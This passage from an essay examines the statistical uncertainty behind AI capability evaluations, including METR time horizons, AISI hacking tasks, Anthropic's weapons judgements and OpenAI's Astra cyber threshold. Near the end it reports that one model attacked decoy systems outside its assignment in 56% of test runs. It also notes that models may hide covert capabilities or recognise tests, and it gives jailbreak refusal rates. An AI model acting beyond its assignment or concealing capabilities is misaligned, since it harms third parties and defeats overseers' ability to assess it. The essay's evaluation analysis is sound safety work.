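where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

METR computes its interval with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. It draws task families at random from the ones it has, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. It fits the curve again, repeats the procedure many times and reports the spread of the results. This treats families, tasks and attempts as samples, so the interval applies to new tasks from new families and includes all three sources of variance in the earlier example of four exercise families.

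Resampling only the attempts, and not the tasks, would give a much narrower interval. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task and reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones about half the time, the intraclass correlation is about 0.67 and the design effect is 4.3, so six runs on one task give about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. For the average success rate on tasks of this length, an error bar that covered only the tested tasks would be a little over a quarter as wide as one for the wider population of tasks.

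For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The "or more" reflects the limit of the test suite and doesn't make 16 hours a statistical lower bound, since the interval extends well below it. Few of the tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so there is little data on where the model's success rate falls to half, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. More runs on the same tasks would hardly help. METR (2026) instead enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks that take eight hours or longer. By the square-root rule, that increase alone would reduce the standard error from the choice of long tasks by about a third, and METR reported much tighter intervals for recent models.

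Which end of the interval matters depends on the safety argument. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't do work that takes a person a 40-hour week. A horizon of 16 hours seems to support that argument, but an upper limit of 55 hours doesn't. Someone arguing that the model can already do a day's work would look at the lower limit of 8.5 hours, which is just long enough.

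The interval also leaves out some kinds of error. For example, the bootstrap doesn't resample the people who set the human times. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in those times could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would lower a 16-hour horizon to about 11 hours, and a 60% reduction would lower it to about 6.4 hours, which is below the published interval.

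METR says its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and can be scored by a computer. It calls them "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole. The human completion times are those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. METR expects time horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The interval of 8.5 to 55 hours therefore supports a claim about tasks like those in the suite, but not one about jobs. Applying it to a dangerous capability would require a separate argument that the suite resembles the harmful work.

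AISI applies the same method to a collection of self-contained hacking tasks. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, and explicitly limits this estimate to tasks that resemble the ones in its collection. It calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, which suits a claim about similar tasks. AISI also reports that it gave the models a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and says that results under this limit understate what they can do.

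AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Resampling those tasks always gives a perfect score, so it shows no uncertainty from them. The bound for a record with no successes can be reversed for a perfect record. If the six were a random sample of long hacking tasks, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the model's average success rate on such tasks is at least 61%. That result would not by itself show that the model meets AISI's 80% standard on them. Nor can the six tasks show that the model falls short of any higher standard, so they can't support an argument that it lacks a capability. AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from its ranges because it has only two.

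### Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic still makes an inability argument about the most serious chemical and biological threats. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, treats the model as able to help with known weapons (CB-1) but unable to provide the help with novel weapons that would count as CB-2. In an independent review of an earlier judgement, MCNAIR describes the concern behind CB-2 as a well-resourced team using a model to replace extremely specialised expertise.

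Anthropic's argument for Opus 5.5 is mainly a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. It says these weaknesses limit how well the model could substitute for scarce human experts. The card's summary doesn't give a margin for "modestly" or an error bar for the difference, so a reader can't tell whether the claim covers only the evaluations Anthropic ran or weapons work more generally, which is clearly what the threshold concerns.

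The word "disqualifying" also adds a necessity argument to the comparison. If designing a novel weapon requires an ability the model lacks, Anthropic needn't show that its tasks are typical of weapons work, but it must show that the team using the model couldn't supply that ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Anthropic attributed that earlier model's weakness in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and a habit of over-engineering. A skilled scientist working with a model might correct both faults, and tests in which the model works alone can't show whether that would happen.

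Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 drew on both automated tests and evaluations that people ran, and MCNAIR pointed out how much it depended on the human-intensive ones. Such evaluations measure something closer to the actual threat than automated tests do, but they have their own sampling weakness. Suppose 30 scientists, half of them with a model's help, work on the same two design problems. The trial has a reasonable sample of scientists but only two problems, much as Clark's psychologists had many readers but few words.

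Task scores show how similar Opus 5.5 is to Mythos 5.1, but experts had to judge which weaknesses would prevent real weapons work, and the assessment of Opus 5.5 relies on that judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had reached it with some uncertainty three weeks earlier. Any mistake in it also affects the assessment of Opus 5.5, however closely the two models match. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so a reader who compares this judgement with older ones has to check that they use the same threshold.

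Anthropic relies on different evidence for its claim that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its research staff. Its internal measures don't show that AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Because the claim is only about its own work, Anthropic can observe the result directly instead of inferring it from proxy tasks. But it is hard to measure the pace and to predict what a new model will do once everyone uses it.

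Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with this conclusion. METR (2026) assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It tested the model for ten business days on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. With a sample this small, a model that failed all five could still have an average success rate as high as 45% on such tasks, even if the five were drawn at random. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

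### OpenAI's judgement on critical cyber capability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. It cited several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no tasks, attempts or scores. OpenAI no longer had a good enough argument that Astra lacked the capability, and on that basis it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls.

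On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. A model can meet it either by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, known as *zero-days*, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

OpenAI described three main pieces of evidence:

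- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws.
- Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code through such flaws far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two zero-days.
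- Experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

The text gives no error bars. The claim that Astra can exploit unknown flaws in hardened software does not need them, because working attacks prove it. The claim that it can do so in "many" systems requires a further inference. The twenty V8 flaws all come from one piece of software, so, like test sets from a single code repository, they cannot show how results vary between pieces of software. The expert tests add a browser and an operating system. Attacks on widely used software could reach millions of computers, but they would not show that Astra can break many different systems. Security experts can reasonably judge that a model with these skills would succeed on other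 software, and OpenAI's conclusion appears to depend on that judgement as well as on the scores.

That seems an acceptable basis for this decision. If OpenAI is wrong about "many", it has imposed stricter safeguards than its rules required, whereas wrongly placing a dangerous model below the threshold would have left it with too few. A developer therefore needs much stronger evidence about untested systems to place a model below such a threshold than above it. The final decision is also a judgment rather than a statistical result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

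### Where inability arguments have lapsed

The 2024 safety-case template uses the worked example of a model that can't raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. This example no longer fits the leading models. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic no longer relies on the claim that Opus 5.5 can't help with known chemical and biological weapons, and deploys it with expanded biological safeguards.

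Anthropic still makes claims of inability about novel weapons and about replacing its researchers. It is more guarded on cyberattacks, saying only that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked. The August risk report also relies on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Running more tasks of the same kind would not remove either doubt.

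Saturated tests make the remaining claims harder to support, because a suite that a model always passes can't put an upper limit on its ability. thezvi complained that Opus 5's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". Expert judgement can be more reliable than vibes, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a list of failed tasks would be.

When a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, it has to show that its safeguards work, and that evidence also comes from samples. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average offers limited reassurance if attackers can look for a prompt among the other 8.5%, although OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to catch misuse. In another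 test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack decoy systems outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in its text. If there were 100, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be about 3%, and it would apply only to those decoys.
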